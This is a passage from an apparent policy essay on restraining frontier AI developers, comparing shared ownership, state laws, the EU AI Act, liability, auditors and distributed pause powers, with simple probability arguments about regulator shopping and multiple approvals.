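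Shared ownership could weaken the race. Suppose the people who control Alpha also own shares in Beta, and value a point earned by Beta at *s* and a point earned by Alpha at 1. If Beta tests carefully, they get 3 + 3*s* when Alpha tests and 4 when it rushes. If Beta rushes, they get 4*s* when Alpha tests and 1 + *s* when it rushes. In both cases they do better if Alpha tests, as long as *s* is above one third. Competition authorities dislike such shareholdings because rivals with the same owners have less reason to compete. The subscribers sued over the proposed slowdown because it would also have reduced competition.

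Shares also spread profits more easily than control. Founders who own 10 per cent of a company's shares have 53 per cent of the votes if each of their shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. Foreign owners would depend on a government that could tax them heavily or seize their holdings, and after an intelligence explosion they might have no way to object. Bostrom's proposal therefore gives more people a stake in the outcome, but it limits the winner only as long as the winner respects property rights.

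| Mechanism | Does it bind every competitor? | Can the largest companies capture it? | Can it stop a company in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Large developers active in the state | Partly, since they write their frameworks and choose their auditors | No |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | No developer has to hire a verifier | Partly, since their engineers help to draft the standards | No |
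| **EU AI Act** | Everyone who supplies such models in Europe | Less easily | It can remove a model from the European market |
| **Liability and insurance** | Anyone whom a court can reach | Yes, by lobbying for limits | Rarely, because most cases follow the harm |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Only companies that admit them | Yes, through familiarity and pay | They can only warn |
| **White House accord** | Six companies | Yes, since they set the standards | Only if the company's own board acts |
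| **Open Global Investment** | Only companies that sell shares widely | Yes, through voting rights | Only if the company's board or home government acts |

### Will companies choose the mildest rules?

Supporters of central control can reply that many weak authorities may be worse than one, because companies will go to the least strict. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues for a federal and polycentric system for AI, but it reports industry warnings that compliance costs will drive development to less restrictive places.

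American banking shows the danger of letting companies choose their regulator. Before the financial crisis, lenders could change regulators by changing the kind of licence they held. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

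How well several authorities restrain an AI developer depends on whether it must satisfy all of them or may choose among them. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous model. A developer that needs only one approval, and can try all five auditors, has a 41 per cent chance of getting it. If it needs all five, the chance is one in 100,000. The stricter system also blocks more safe models. If each auditor independently has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe model, only 59 per cent of safe models will pass all five. Real auditors share methods and blind spots, so the difference between the two systems would be smaller.

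The state laws are mostly cumulative. Illinois applies its rules to companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models there, so a company that moved its head office to Texas would still be covered if it served customers in Chicago. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template. So far the rules have become stricter as they spread. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and Illinois also requires audits. A developer may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois one only if the federal standard includes independent audits and the state designates it as substantially equivalent. Congress could still override all three states with a milder law, which would bring back the weakness of relying on a single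 authority.

Rules that apply based on where a company's customers are don't cover a model that has no customers, and the most dangerous AI may be one that a company keeps for its own research. To stop work on it, somebody must have power over the laboratory. Several bodies could share that power, each able to order a two-week pause that only a court could extend. If each of three bodies independently had a 5 per cent chance of ordering a needless pause in a given year, a company would face at least one needless pause in about 14 per cent of years. Those pauses would do little harm compared with a disaster, and none of the three bodies could use the power to choose who builds AI. But they would have no power over a foreign developer, and a president who wanted the work to continue might tell the company to ignore them.
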